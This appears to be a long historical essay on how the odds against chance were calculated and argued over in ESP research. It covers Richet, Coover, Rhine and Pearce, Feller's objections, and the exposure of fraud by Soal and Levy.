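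Jessica Utts and Ray Hyman reviewed the same experiments, and both thought the hit rates were too high to be due to chance. Hyman also admitted that he could not identify a definite flaw that would explain the most recent results.

Utts concluded that psychic functioning was well established by the standards used in any other area of science. Her reason was that the programme's laboratories had found effects of about the same size as ganzfeld experimenters had found elsewhere, and she thought it unlikely that the same flaw had affected them all. She saw little point in running more experiments just to prove that the effect existed, and thought researchers should study how it worked instead.

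Hyman did not think that ruling out chance showed the results were psychic. No independent researchers had yet repeated the recent experiments, and in many of them the programme's director had been the only judge of how well the descriptions matched the targets. Flaws in earlier psi experiments had sometimes taken years to find, so Hyman thought that failing to find one immediately meant little. He was also unimpressed that different experiments gave effects of similar size, since many causes can produce a small excess of hits, and without a theory of psi there was no reason to expect one particular size.

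Utts's argument is the better one if the only alternatives are psi and luck. Hyman objected that an undiscovered ordinary cause could also explain the results. Neither reviewer could tell from the hit rates how likely such a cause was, so both relied on judgement. Utts thought agreement between laboratories made it improbable, while Hyman thought the field's history made it quite probable. He wanted other laboratories to reproduce the results with an independent judge before anyone drew a conclusion.

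Whether the small laboratory effect was real hardly mattered to the CIA, because even a real effect of that size would not have helped a spy who needed to know which building to watch. The evaluators also examined the intelligence work and found that the viewers' reports were vague and often wrong, and that no one had ever used them to guide an operation. The agency declined to take over the programme, which closed in 1995.

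## Ruling out chance: card guessing and the dispute over statistics

In 1995, Utts and Hyman agreed that chance could not explain the remote-viewing results but disagreed about what could. The debate over card guessing had reached much the same point by about 1940, after half a century of dispute over how to calculate the odds against chance and how high those odds had to be.

### Richet and Edgeworth

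The French physiologist Charles Richet thought telepathy was "capricious, wandering, uncertain", so in an 1884 paper he tested whether guesses of known probability were right more often when somebody nearby was thinking of the answer, rather than looking for spectacular successes. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Richet’s ‘La Suggestion Mentale’*, his subjects made 1,833 guesses at playing cards and got 510 right, where chance predicts 458. That figure fits guesses at the suit, which have a one in four chance. The standard deviation is about 18.5 hits, so the result was 2.8 standard deviations above expectation, with a p-value of about 0.003.

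But Richet had collected 2,927 card guesses in all. The 1,833 guesses came from series of a hundred or fewer, which he separated out after noticing that people did worse in longer ones. He therefore chose the cutoff from the same scores he then used it to judge. The other 1,094 guesses produced only about five more hits than expected by chance. Counting all the guesses raises the p-value to about 0.008, which is still low.

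Richet concluded that the odds were two to one in favor of mental suggestion being real. The American logician Christine Ladd-Franklin thought he did not understand probability well enough for his subtler deductions to be useful. Edmund Gurney of the Society for Psychical Research called the paper a landmark but objected to deriving a probability for telepathy itself from a count of hits.

The economist Edgeworth tried to do this properly in two papers of 1885 and 1886, and Utts summarises his reasoning. Before looking at the data, he treated "only chance" and "some additional agency" as equally probable. Suppose the data have probability p if only chance is at work and q if something else is too. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives p ÷ (p + q) as the probability that it was all chance. If q is close to 1 and p is tiny, this is roughly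 p. Edgeworth applied the method to results the Society had already published and got a probability of 0.99996 against chance, which he regarded as physical certainty.

Edgeworth's starting probability of one half is defensible because he assigned it to every cause other than chance, including trickery and carelessness, and not to telepathy alone. He therefore added that the calculus is "silent as to the nature of that agency". In one experiment he analysed, one person made up a string of eight letters and another tried to guess it. Edgeworth treated the letters as if a machine had drawn them at random, but people have favourite letters, so two people with similar favourites will agree more often than his calculation allows, even without telepathy.

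### Coover's threshold

In 1912 Stanford University appointed the psychologist John Coover to a fellowship in psychical research, and in 1917 he published the first large American study. His students made 10,000 guesses at cards from a pack of forty (an ordinary pack without the court cards). For each guess, a sender drew a card and rolled a die. If the number was odd, the sender looked at the card and concentrated on it. If it was even, the sender kept the face hidden until the guesser, who faced away, had written down an answer.

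Guessers did almost equally well whether or not the sender had looked at the card. They named the whole card correctly in 153 of 5,135 attempts (2.98 per cent) when the sender had looked, and in 141 of 4,865 attempts (2.90 per cent) when the sender had not. Coover concluded that there was no trace of thought transference. The philosopher F. C. S. Schiller objected that the second condition was not a proper control, because a clairvoyant could have read the hidden card directly. It was still a good control for telepathy, which Coover had set out to test.

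The later dispute was mostly about how small a p-value has to be. To illustrate his method, Coover picked a very favourable figure from his tables, a group of 518 guesses in which 30.1 per cent of the suits were right, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. He calculated a probability of 0.0062 that chance would produce a larger deviation, but did not accept this as decisive. He required a probability of 0.0000221, which he called the usual standard of scientific work. The group would have needed about 33 per cent of suits right to meet it.

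Psi Encyclopedia's *Coover Telepathy Experiments* recounts that Thouless later called this standard "absurdly" high. By modern conventions, 0.0062 would count as significant. But Coover scored ten groups of guesses in the telepathy condition four ways each (whole card, colour, number and suit), so 0.0062 was the best of about forty figures. If the figures were independent, luck would produce at least one as good in about a fifth of such tables. Coover was therefore right not to be impressed, though the number of figures is a better reason than his threshold.

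That reason does not apply to the total. Over all 10,000 guesses, chance predicts 250 complete hits, and the students made 294. Thouless put the odds against this at about 200 to 1. The result is significant at the usual 0.05 level, which requires 281 hits when both high and low scores are counted, but not under Coover's rule, which requires 317.

Coover died before finishing his reply, and his successor, John Kennedy, completed it in 1939. They argued that telepathy was so improbable to begin with that it needed a strict test, and that recording mistakes could account for a small excess of correct guesses. The first argument depends on how plausible telepathy is, which no calculation from the cards can settle.

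Rhine thought that Coover had missed a discovery. Five of the twelve best scorers in the telepathy condition were also among the ten best in the other condition, while luck alone would give an overlap of one or two people. The probability of an overlap of five or more by chance is about 0.002, but Rhine chose the cut-offs of twelve and ten after seeing the scores, which weakens the evidence. A sender who kept careless records would also have raised a guesser's score in both conditions. Rhine was right that the same students should be tested again, but Coover never did this.

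### The arithmetic of Rhine's cards

Some critics doubted that a subject guessing at Rhine's 25-card pack would average five hits by luck, since only 24 cards remain after the first. The science editor of The New York Times answered them in an article that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in 1938 (*Rhine Experiment*, Papers Past). If the subject calls "star" twice, the first card is a star in one case out of five, which leaves four stars among the remaining 24 cards. In the other four cases, five stars are left. The average chance of a hit on the second call is therefore (4 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) ÷ 5 ÷ 24, which is exactly one in five. This result holds as long as nobody tells the subject which calls were right.

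Calling one symbol more often than the others does not help either. A subject who calls "circle" 25 times gets exactly five hits.

To judge a score, Rhine also needed to know how much scores vary from five by chance. He used the formula for independent guesses, 25 × 0.2 × 0.8, which gives a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 4, so the standard deviation is 2 hits. Hubert Pearce, one of his best subjects, averaged 9.6 hits per pack in his first thousand trials, according to Rhine in *The First Serious Criticism (of the Duke Experiments)*. That is 384 hits in 40 packs, compared with the 200 expected by chance. The standard deviation for 40 packs is about 12.6 hits, so Pearce's total was more than 14 standard deviations above chance.

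Chester Kellogg, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, was the most persistent critic of this calculation. He pointed out that the guesses are not independent, because each card that has gone changes what is left. This is correct, and the size of the error is easy to work out for a subject who calls each symbol five times:

- Two calls of the same symbol are both right with probability 5/25 × 4/24, or 1/30. For independent guesses it would be 1/25. There are 50 such pairs of calls in a pack.
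- Two calls of different symbols are both right with probability 5/25 × 5/24, or 1/24, which is slightly more than 1/25. There are 250 such pairs.
- The variance rises by twice the sum of these differences, which is 2 × (250/600 − 50/150), or 1/6.

The true variance is therefore 25/6, or about 4.17, and the standard deviation is 2.04 instead of 2. A subject who averages seven hits per pack over a hundred packs scores 200 hits above expectation, which is 10 standard deviations by Rhine's formula and about 9.8 by the corrected one. This is the largest proportion by which Rhine's formula can overstate a result, because a subject who favours some symbols has a smaller variance. The variance is zero for the subject who calls "circle" 25 times.

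In 1937, Charles Stuart and Joseph Greenwood published an analysis that accepted Kellogg's point but showed that it made little difference. Neither man was neutral, since both worked with Rhine and Stuart had been one of his early subjects, but anyone can check their algebra. The New York Times editor made a similar concession about Rhine's use of the normal curve, which is only an approximation here. He wrote that the correct odds might have a few zeros more or fewer but were "stupendous in any case". He added that the English statistician R. A. Fisher saw nothing radically wrong with Rhine's conclusion that something besides chance was at work.

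Kellogg also argued from a bridge hand. He had once been dealt all thirteen spades, against odds of hundreds of billions to one, and saw no reason to be amazed because every other hand is just as improbable. The editor replied that even Kellogg would gasp if the dealer announced the spades before dealing. This is a good reply for Rhine's card tests, since the subject names a symbol and the experimenter counts matches by a fixed rule.

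Some psychic demonstrations have no fixed rule for what counts as a success. In *Statistical Problems in ESP Research*, the statistician and magician Diaconis (1978) described watching a young man known as B.D. at Harvard in 1972. Onlookers named the ace of spades and the three of hearts, and others turned over two packs together, card by card. When the three of hearts appeared in the red pack, B.D. shouted "Fourteen", and the blue pack's three of hearts turned up fourteen cards later. Diaconis listed other outcomes that the audience would have accepted as a success, such as a match one card later or the two aces turning up together. The chance of at least one of these happening was more than one in eight.

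Kellogg's worry about independence is also serious in some experiments. In a well-known test, the Zenith Radio company invited listeners to send in guesses at a sequence of cards. Because people share guessing habits, thousands of guesses at the same sequence are not independent trials. If the sequence happens to suit those habits, many people will score well together. Diaconis concluded that the famous odds from this test came largely from using the wrong formula.

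He also reported how much a subject could gain from learning the results during a run. With Rhine's pack, a subject who sees each card after calling it, and always calls the most common symbol left, averages 8.65 hits. One who learns only whether each call was right can average 6.63. So an experimenter who unknowingly sighs at every miss could produce extra hits that look like ESP. Such feedback would not explain Pearce's 9.6, which is higher than perfect card counting would give. If Pearce did not have ESP, either he had information about cards he had not yet called or the records were wrong.

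Rhine's main evidence for his mathematics was a check that needed no formula. His assistants compared subjects' calls with the wrong pack, such as the one from the run before. Pearce's thousand calls averaged 5.1 hits per run in this check, which is good evidence that the expectation of five was right and that his guessing habits did not happen to match patterns in the card order. But switching packs removes the effect of ordinary information about the target as well as of ESP, so someone who had been reading the symbols through the backs of the cards would also drop to five.

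### What Camp endorsed

Edward Huntington, a Harvard mathematician, was unhappy with Kellogg's attack but did not want to confuse the public with a technical reply. He seems to have persuaded his former student Burton Camp, president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, to issue a short statement instead. Camp gave it to the press at the annual meetings in December 1937, and Utts reprints it.

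Camp said that mathematicians had nothing to say about Rhine's experiments, but that recent work had shown his statistical analysis to be "essentially valid", provided that he had run the experiments properly. He concluded that any fair attack on Rhine would have to use grounds other than mathematics.

Camp's statement endorsed Rhine's method of calculating odds from hits. It did not say that the experiments were sound, that the published scores were complete, or that ESP existed. As far as Utts's account shows, the Institute's members did not vote on it. Many people took the statement as the profession's approval. Diaconis thought that approval was hard to justify and counted it among the errors statisticians had made about ESP.

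Camp's last sentence went too far. Whether a calculation is valid depends partly on how the experimenter selected the scores and decided when to stop, and those are statistical questions too. The next important critic was a mathematician who raised these questions.

### Feller's three objections

William Feller, later one of the century's leading probability theorists, spoke to the mathematics seminar at Duke in April 1940. He objected that the experimenters had shuffled badly, that unsuccessful results had gone unpublished, and that the number of trials had not been fixed in advance. Others had made all three objections before him. Greenwood and Stuart answered them in the *Journal of Parapsychology*.

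Feller's evidence of poor shuffling was mistaken. He compared the recorded order of packs before and after shuffling, found long stretches of symbols that appeared in both, and concluded that the shuffling was unbelievably poor. Greenwood and Stuart replied that any two packs share such stretches, because each symbol occurs five times. A rough calculation supports them. A stretch of three cards can start in 23 places in each pack, which makes 529 pairs of stretches, each with about a 1 in 120 chance of matching. Two perfectly shuffled packs should therefore share about four three-card stretches.

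To prove the point, Greenwood and Stuart made up packs from a table of random numbers and found long matching stretches there too. As Diaconis explains, they had shuffled a fixed set of 25 cards, but Feller thought they had drawn each card at random from the five symbols. Drawing that way would produce exactly five of each symbol only about once in 480 attempts, so he found their results too good to be true. The third edition of his probability textbook, published in 1968, still said that their arithmetic and experiments had "a distinct tinge of the supernatural". When Diaconis asked Feller's students and colleagues about this, they all told him that Feller's mistakes were widely known.

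Feller's second objection is now called the *file-drawer problem*, the bias that arises when unsuccessful studies go unpublished. The size of the bias depends on which results are missing. For the subject who averages seven hits over a hundred packs, if the missing data were whole studies that scored exactly at chance, it would take about 3,450 unreported packs, or 86,000 guesses, to bring the combined result down to the edge of significance. Far fewer would be needed if somebody discarded individual packs with five hits or fewer. About 38 per cent of packs score six or more by luck, and those packs average seven hits, so a subject with no psi could produce the same hundred packs from about 260.

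The published scores alone cannot show which of these happened. The New York Times editor said that Rhine had put all his scores into one total, including those that displeased him. If so, the second kind of selection did not occur at Duke, but readers had to take the laboratory's word for it. The editor also defended Rhine's use of preliminary tests to choose good subjects, writing that one does not study marksmanship by averaging a hundred thousand ordinary riflemen. This defence is sound if the later tests use fresh guesses, because a person who passed the preliminary tests by luck will fall back to five.

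The third objection was *optional stopping*, which means ending data collection when the results look favourable. Rhine had heard it by 1937, and he replied that it assumed an investigator could predict later runs from earlier ones, which is impossible if the results are due to chance. He was right that chance results can't be predicted, but this doesn't answer the objection. Although stopping doesn't make any guess more likely to succeed, it gives the experimenter several chances to calculate the result when the score happens to be high.

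Suppose an experimenter tests a subject who has no psychic ability. The experimenter plans a number of equal batches of guesses, calculates the p-value for the running total after each batch, and stops as soon as it is below 0.05. The approximate probability of a "significant" result is as follows.

| Number of times the experimenter looks | Probability of a significant result by luck |
|---|---|
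| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 17% |

An experimenter who can keep adding batches without limit is certain to reach statistical significance eventually. So optional stopping is a serious problem for results like Richet's and Coover's, which have p-values between 0.05 and 0.001.

Stopping at a good moment is not a serious problem for results as extreme as Rhine's best. The probability of being 9.8 standard deviations above chance at any one look is far below one in a billion billion. Even an experimenter who looked a million times would have less than one chance in a trillion of seeing it. Neither the choice of when to stop nor any of Kellogg's corrections can explain Pearce's scores. Luck alone could explain them only if results had been selected on a large scale, which would be a fault in the laboratory's records, not its formulas.

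### Failed repetitions

If many people had ESP, other laboratories should have found it easily. W. S. Cox of Princeton University tested 132 subjects with playing cards. In 25,064 trials, reported in 1936, he found no evidence of ESP in the group as a whole or in any individual.

Cox's experiment was large enough that even a small general ability would have shown up. With 25,064 guesses, the standard deviation of the overall hit rate is at most about a third of a percentage point. One person as gifted as Pearce, whose hit rate was 38 per cent where chance gives 20, could still have gone unnoticed in the group's total. With about 190 guesses each, such a person would have added only 34 hits, roughly half a standard deviation if the chance rate was one in five as with Rhine's cards. But that person's own score would have been about six standard deviations above chance, and Cox looked at individual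 scores too.

Jastrow, one of the early psychologists who had opposed psychical research, listed more failures in 1938. They included 40,000 trials with seven subjects at Colgate University, 75,000 at Southern Methodist, 6,650 in Glasgow, 105,000 in London, and a long series with 315 students in Chicago. He said that no one had scored above chance under strict conditions. Jastrow was a committed opponent and chose his examples, but the number of trials he listed was of the same order of magnitude as Rhine's own, which by then ran to several hundred thousand. The Colgate study is the weakest of them as a search for rare talent because it tested only seven people.

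Proponents could answer that Rhine's subjects were unusual, or that his laboratory was better at encouraging them. Cox himself wrote that the difference between his results and Rhine's came either from "uncontrollable factors in experimental procedure" or from a difference in the subjects. He did not suggest that Rhine had been lucky, and after the work of 1937 to 1940 it was hard to attribute the published record as a whole to luck. Diaconis, as sceptical as any critic, thought that ruling out luck conceded very little. A tiny p-value rules out a simple model of random guessing, but if the experimenter did not control what the subject could see or hear, nobody had a good reason to believe that model in the first place.

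## Ruling out cues, errors and fraud

Ruling out luck does not explain why the guesses matched the cards. Rhine's most spectacular result is an example. He reported that Pearce, a divinity student, once named 25 cards in a row after Rhine offered him a hundred dollars for each correct call. The probability of doing this by luck is about one in 298 quadrillion.

Martin Gardner pointed out in The New York Review of Books in May 1966 that nobody but Rhine and Pearce was in the room. Rhine never published a clear account of how he had handled the cards. Gardner wrote to ask Pearce whether Rhine had been looking at the face of each card during the call, and got no answer. The odds against getting the result by chance are the same whether Pearce was clairvoyant, saw the cards reflected in something, or made a few mistakes that Rhine forgot.

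### Ordinary causes and the controls against them

The most common ordinary cause of apparent ESP is *sensory leakage*, in which information reaches a subject through normal channels the experimenter failed to block. In 1938 Britt showed that he could easily read Rhine's printed cards from the back. The psychologist Terence Hines told The Scientist that subjects were less accurate when the symbols were on thicker card, and that Rhine let some subjects shuffle the pack and ran some trials in his car. A subject may see a card reflected in the experimenter's glasses, or notice that the experimenter pauses before a star. Honest subjects can use such clues without realising it.

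Experimenters can deal with most of this by putting the cards behind a screen, or better in another building, and by keeping the target from anyone in contact with the subject. Wrapping the cards is less reliable. Pavel Stepanek, a Czech library clerk whom parapsychologists tested for more than ten years, guessed whether a card inside an envelope lay green or white side up. Palmer (1978), a leading proponent, concedes in his long review *Extrasensory Perception* that Stepanek tended strongly to base his calls on visual cues from the envelopes. When the experimenters hid the envelopes inside larger covers, his calls still followed particular envelopes. Proponents named this the "focusing effect" and took it as ESP directed at the envelope. A critic would first ask whether he could still recognise an envelope through its cover, for example by its stiffness or a bulge.

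Recording errors can matter in long experiments. Suppose a subject makes 10,000 guesses at Rhine's cards, and the scorer turns one guess in a hundred from a miss into a hit. That adds 100 hits, putting the expected total 2.5 standard deviations above chance. Luck alone would produce a total at least that high only about six times in a thousand. Experimenters can guard against such errors by having one person record the guesses and another record the targets, before either sees the other's list, and having a third person compare the lists.

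Some subjects cheat. In 1955 Soal began testing two thirteen-year-old cousins from North Wales, Glyn and Ieuan Jones, one as sender and the other as guesser. Their early scores impressed witnesses in London, but after the boys returned home, observers caught Ieuan signalling by coughing, sniffing and creaking his chair. Soal continued the tests, and according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, the boys later scored 2.5 times the chance rate while standing 99 feet apart on a playing field.

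The psychologist C. E. M. Hansel, a determined critic of these experiments, suggested that the boys had used a whistle too high for adults to hear. In 1959 the statistician Christopher Scott showed that this was possible by hiding such a whistle under his shirt and working it with his arm, though his demonstration did not prove that the boys had done it. When the BBC tested them that year with equipment that could detect such sounds, it found no signals, but the boys knew about the equipment and scored at chance. Colleagues had urged Soal to put the boys in separate houses, which would have been a much better test, but he had resisted because he thought changes inhibited the effect.

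Cheating by an experimenter is the hardest to control, because the experimenter usually designs the controls. The best protection is to have two people run the experiment and keep duplicate records, so that neither can alter every copy.

### Could Pearce have cheated?

Palmer thought the Pearce–Pratt distance series, which ran from August 1933 to March 1934, was probably the most important of Rhine's early experiments. J. Gaither Pratt, a graduate student who worked for Rhine, met Pearce in his research room, where they synchronized their watches. Pearce then walked to a cubicle at the back of the Duke library. Pratt shuffled a pack, cut it face down, and at the agreed minute placed the top card on a book without looking at it. Every minute he replaced it with the next card, while Pearce wrote down a guess for each one.

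After going through two packs, Pratt turned the cards over and wrote down their order in duplicate. He sealed one copy for Rhine, and Pearce did the same with his guesses. Pratt worked in two buildings during the series, about 100 and 250 yards from the library.

This design rules out most ordinary causes. Pearce could not see the backs of the cards from another building, Pratt could not give the targets away because he did not know them, and the separate records would have revealed any copying mistakes. According to the Society for Psychical Research's *J Gaither Pratt*, Pearce got 558 hits in 1,850 guesses, compared with the 370 expected by chance. That is more than ten standard deviations above expectation. To explain the excess, accidental errors would have had to turn about a tenth of all his guesses into hits.

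But nobody was watching Pearce. Hansel visited Rhine's laboratory around 1960 and worked out that Pearce could have left the library, slipped into an empty room across the corridor from Pratt's, stood on a chair, and looked through the glass above the door while Pratt was recording the cards. The synchronised watches would have told him when to be there. He would have needed to see only about three cards in each pack, because someone who knows three and guesses the other 22 will average 7.4 hits, and Pearce averaged 7.5.

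To show that this was possible, Hansel asked one of Rhine's staff to go through a pack in an office while he stayed in a room down the hall. He crept back, looked through a crack above the door, and scored 22 out of 25. Gardner reported that the researcher was completely mystified, but Pratt said the researcher had laughed and asked Hansel what he had done. Pratt also said Hansel had chosen a different room, where a temporary partition left the crack.

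Pratt's main reply, in The New York Review of Books (1966), was that Hansel's floor plan put the corridor windows in the wrong places and that nobody could have seen the cards from across the hall. Hansel had admitted that the plan was not to scale. Palmer says that Pratt later obtained the original blueprints and that they discredited Hansel's theory. Gardner answered that Pearce could have stood in the corridor and looked through the window of Pratt's own room. Pratt thought it absurd that anyone would do this day after day in a busy corridor. Gardner replied that he believed more than half the sessions had taken place in the evening.

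In their second exchange in The New York Review of Books, they disagreed about whether Pratt's door had a glass panel above it in 1933. The university had since altered the rooms, and Hansel said the laboratory never sent him the details it had promised. So Pratt seems to have ruled out the particular trick Hansel described, but not the possibility that Pearce looked in. Covering the windows or having someone sit with Pearce would have made the argument unnecessary.

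Hansel did not say that Pearce had cheated. He made two claims about experiments of this kind. The first was that an experiment whose result might have another cause cannot be conclusive proof of ESP. This is hard to dispute, since Rhine and Pratt sealed the records so that readers would not have to rely on anyone's honesty, yet readers still have to rely on Pearce's. The second was that "any possible known cause" of a high score is far more likely than ESP. Like George Price's earlier argument in *Science* for fraud, this is a judgement about how improbable ESP is, and it does not depend on the floor plan.

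Palmer called this way of arguing the "Hume Game", after the philosopher David Hume's argument about miracles, and complained that the critic can hardly lose. If one trick proves impossible, the critic can propose another, and can finally say that everyone was lying. Palmer preferred the parapsychologist Champe Ransom's 1971 rule that a result supports ESP to the degree that the evidence for an honest experiment outweighs the evidence for fraud.

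Ransom's rule works only if somebody has looked for fraud in a way that could have found it. In the Pearce–Pratt series, the lack of evidence of fraud means very little, because a glance through a window leaves no trace on a score sheet. But the possibility of a trick isn't evidence that Pearce used it. His scores would be about equally likely if he had ESP or if he had peeked, so they don't favor either explanation.

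A suspicion is more useful when it predicts something in the data. In an experiment that Pratt and J. L. Woodruff ran in 1938 and 1939, the subject hung five cards, one for each symbol, in a row on one side of a screen. Woodruff sat on the other side with the pack and laid each card opposite whichever hanging card the subject pointed to. He could not see the symbols on the hanging cards, which should have kept him from cheating by putting a card in the right place. But Hansel noticed that Woodruff learned the order of the hanging cards during scoring, and could sometimes have guessed where a card would be in the next run if the subject had not rearranged them thoroughly.

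Hansel found the cards at the two ends easiest to track, so he predicted an excess of hits on those symbols and found it in the highest scorer's records. Other analysts later found a similar but weaker pattern in four more high scorers. Pratt replied that the end cards might attract more ESP because subjects noticed them more. He also showed that the best subject scored more hits on end cards that had moved than on those that had not, which does not fit the idea that the experimenter relied on an old order. This evidence is far from decisive, but it is better than anything either side had about Pearce.

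### Soal and the altered figures

Soal, a mathematics lecturer at Queen Mary College in London, began as one of Rhine's harshest critics. In the 1930s he collected more than 120,000 card guesses without finding any sign of ESP. According to the Center for Inquiry (1984), he tested 160 people between 1934 and 1939, including the medium Eileen Garrett, who had scored very highly for Rhine. Whately Carington then urged him to compare each guess with the cards just before and after the intended one. Soal found that two people, the photographer Basil Shackleton and Gloria Stewart, a housewife, had scored well on these adjacent cards.

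Finding two good scorers among 160 people by searching old data for a new pattern is not very strong evidence. But Soal rightly tested the two again with new guesses, and Diaconis wrote that the design of these later experiments fell within familiar scientific practice.

From 1941 to 1943 Soal and Mollie Goldney, of the Society for Psychical Research, tested Shackleton in 40 sessions. They usually worked as follows:

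- Soal brought a list of random digits from 1 to 5. One experimenter sat with the list on one side of a screen and the sender sat on the other. Shackleton was in the next room, with the door open.
- The sender shuffled five pictures of animals and laid them in a row, so that only she knew which animal was number 1, which was number 2, and so on.
- For each guess, the experimenter called out to Shackleton and held up a digit at a hole in the screen. The sender looked at the animal in that position, and Shackleton wrote down an animal's initial.
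- After 50 guesses, the experimenters used the sender's order to turn Shackleton's letters into digits, wrote them beside the targets, and counted the hits.

Shuffling the animals kept the experimenter whose voice Shackleton could hear from knowing which animal the sender was looking at, so a change of tone could not have helped him. Soal also invited witnesses, who watched at the end of each session as somebody copied the score sheets by hand and posted the copies to C. D. Broad, a professor of philosophy at Cambridge.

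Shackleton consistently scored above chance on the card after the one the sender was looking at. When the experimenters doubled the speed, he scored above chance on the card two ahead. When the sender did not know which animal she was touching, he scored at chance. In some sessions an experimenter chose each target at the last moment by drawing a counter from a bag, so a correct guess about the next card seemed to require precognition. Soal then tested Stewart for five years with a new colleague, Frederick Bateman. She made more than 33,000 guesses and got about 25 per cent right. Chance would give 20 per cent, so her score was more than 22 standard deviations above expectation.

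In 1944 Broad announced in the journal *Philosophy* that Soal had established telepathic precognition by experiment. London University awarded Soal a doctorate for his research, and the Society for Psychical Research made him its president. In 1957 Hyman, who was not a believer, reviewed the criticisms and found no plausible alternative explanation except fraud.

Soal's exposure took decades, and Scott (1988), who played a part in it, tells the story in *S.G. Soal*. In 1955 Price described several ways Soal could have cheated with others' help. The next year critics asked for the original score sheets, and Soal admitted that he had lost them on a train, although he had written in 1954 that anyone could recheck them. Hansel (1959), in *Experimental Evidence for Extra-Sensory-Perception*, then argued that only trickery could account for certain features of the published scores. Hansel thought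 the sender had swapped cards, but Soal showed that this could not explain all the results.

In 1960 Soal finally had to publish an accusation that Gretl Albert, one of his senders, had made during the experiments. She had told Goldney that she saw Soal changing 1s into 4s and 5s on a score sheet. Goldney had looked at the sheets and found nothing suspicious, but she kept a written report, and Soal had prevented its publication by threatening to sue for libel.

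Scott and his colleague P. Haskell worked out what the records should look like if Albert was right. Soal would have changed a 1 only where Shackleton had guessed 4 or 5, since changing it elsewhere would not produce a hit. The records should therefore show too few 1s opposite those guesses and too many hits on 4 and 5. In 1973 they reported both patterns in three of the 40 sessions, including the one where Albert had been the sender. The changes were enough to account for all the above-chance scoring in those three sessions. Palmer, writing before the next discovery, admitted that none of Soal's defenders had refuted the central argument, but he did not consider the case conclusive.

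Betty Markwick, a member of the Society for Psychical Research, settled the question in 1978. She was looking for the published tables from which Soal said he had taken his random digits, but found instead that his target lists repeated stretches of up to 25 digits from earlier sessions. This alone could have been laziness. But some of the repeated stretches contained an extra digit, as if 2 4 1 3 5 in one session had become 2 4 1 5 3 5 in a later one. Roe reports in *The Problem of Fraud in Parapsychology* that about three-quarters of these extra digits were hits, compared with about one in five expected by chance. Without them, the scores fell to chance. Soal had probably left gaps in his lists, or digits that were easy to alter, and filled them in once he knew what Shackleton had guessed.

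The precautions guarded against almost everyone except Soal, who wrote the target lists. Broad's copies didn't stop him, because they were made only at the end of the session, after he had had a chance to alter the sheets. But the copies survived when the originals did not, and Markwick used them to make her discovery.

She and the psychiatrist Donald West later examined the Stewart records and published their findings in 2018. Most of the sheets were rewritten copies with imitations of the witnesses' signatures, and when they showed one to Bateman, he said that his signature was a forgery. After 1978 most parapsychologists accepted that Soal had cheated. Many thought that some of Shackleton's scores might still be genuine, but nobody can now tell which of them are, if any.

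### How Levy's colleagues caught him

In 1974 Walter J. Levy was director of Rhine's Institute for Parapsychology in Durham, North Carolina, and people expected him to succeed Rhine. He studied psi in animals. One of his experiments tested whether rats could influence a random generator to give them more electrical stimulation in the pleasure centres of their brains. The equipment ran and recorded by itself, which should have left little room for human error. Three younger colleagues, James Kennedy, Jim Davis and Jerry Levin, began to wonder why Levy spent so much time near it.

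They secretly connected a second recorder to the generator, and Davis hid and watched. Their record showed ordinary random output. Levy's official record showed the rats getting more stimulation than chance predicts, because he was pulling out a plug at chosen moments. When Rhine confronted him, Levy admitted faking that experiment but said that his earlier work was sound and that other laboratories had repeated it. Rhine wrote to everyone he thought might be about to cite Levy's results. Fifteen months later, Rhine concluded that none of Levy's studies had completely ruled out dishonesty and that he had to discard them all.

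In *Experimenter Fraud*, Kennedy explains why Levy's colleagues did not simply inspect his data. The most obvious trace of the cheating was a series of long, extremely improbable runs of hits, but Levy had presented these as a psi effect and the laboratory had accepted that. Pratt had defended the Woodruff experiment similarly, by suggesting that the end cards attracted ESP. Parapsychologists can treat a strange pattern in the data as a discovery when most sciences would count it against the researcher.

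Levin had earlier seen Levy behaving oddly near some wires and had covered them with tape. This stopped any tampering there, but it also warned Levy and ended the chance of catching him in that line of research. Psi Encyclopedia's *Preventing Researcher Fraud* contrasts the trap, which took a few days, with the investigation of Soal, which took more than sixty years.

### From one conclusive experiment to repetition

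Henry Sidgwick told the first meeting of the Society for Psychical Research in 1882 that its members would have done all they could when the critic had "nothing left to allege except that the investigator is in the trick". Soal reached that point in 1957, but he had in fact committed fraud. Adding witnesses is worthwhile because each one makes a conspiracy more difficult, but readers then have to trust the witnesses, and no experiment can rule out dishonesty by everyone who ran it.

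Utts quotes Hyman's recollection that the main critics had once told Rhine and Soal that a single "fraud-proof" experiment would convince them. Later they wanted repetition, and Utts says this was because they realised that one experiment could succeed by chance. Hansel suggested that a result significant at the 0.01 level should hold up in two more sets of trials, which would bring the odds against luck to about a million to one. Utts objects that this standard ignores the size of the experiments.

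The possibility of fraud is a better reason than luck to want results repeated, since luck was never what made Pearce's scores doubtful, but other people have to do the repeating. Soal repeated his own success for years. Goldney tried, mostly in vain, to persuade him to let others test Shackleton. When Pratt tested Stewart in America, she scored at chance, though by then she had reportedly lost her ability.

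Proponents reply that this much suspicion would wreck any science. Palmer argued that no experiment in any field is conclusive, and that researchers cannot do good work if others question their honesty whenever they report something unwelcome. Roe adds that parapsychology is not unusually dishonest. He cites a pooled analysis of surveys in which about 2 per cent of scientists admitted fabricating or falsifying data at least once, and about 14 per cent knew of a colleague who had. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychology professor, invented data for at least 55 papers, but nobody concluded from this that social psychology has no subject matter.

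The comparison is fair to parapsychologists as people, but Scott replies that it misses a difference between the subjects. Stapel's colleagues did not need his papers to show that prejudice exists, whereas proponents of ESP needed experiments like Soal's to show that ESP exists. Scott overstates this when he says that every other ESP experiment had weaker controls, because later laboratories automated much of their work (though so had Levy). Still, exposing one fraud does more damage in a field that relies on a few outstanding results, and Soal and Levy had been among parapsychology's most respected researchers. The rate of fraud is also uncertain in every field because, as Kennedy (2024) points out in *Addressing researcher fraud*, nobody knows how much goes undetected.

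Kennedy is also sceptical about repetition as a safeguard. When a second laboratory fails to get a result, people can always blame different subjects or a different atmosphere, and they almost never suspect fraud. If Levy was telling the truth about other laboratories, successful repetitions had not exposed him either. Repetition can still make any one person's honesty matter less, because if dozens of unconnected teams can produce an effect, the evidence for it no longer depends on whether Pearce stayed in the library.

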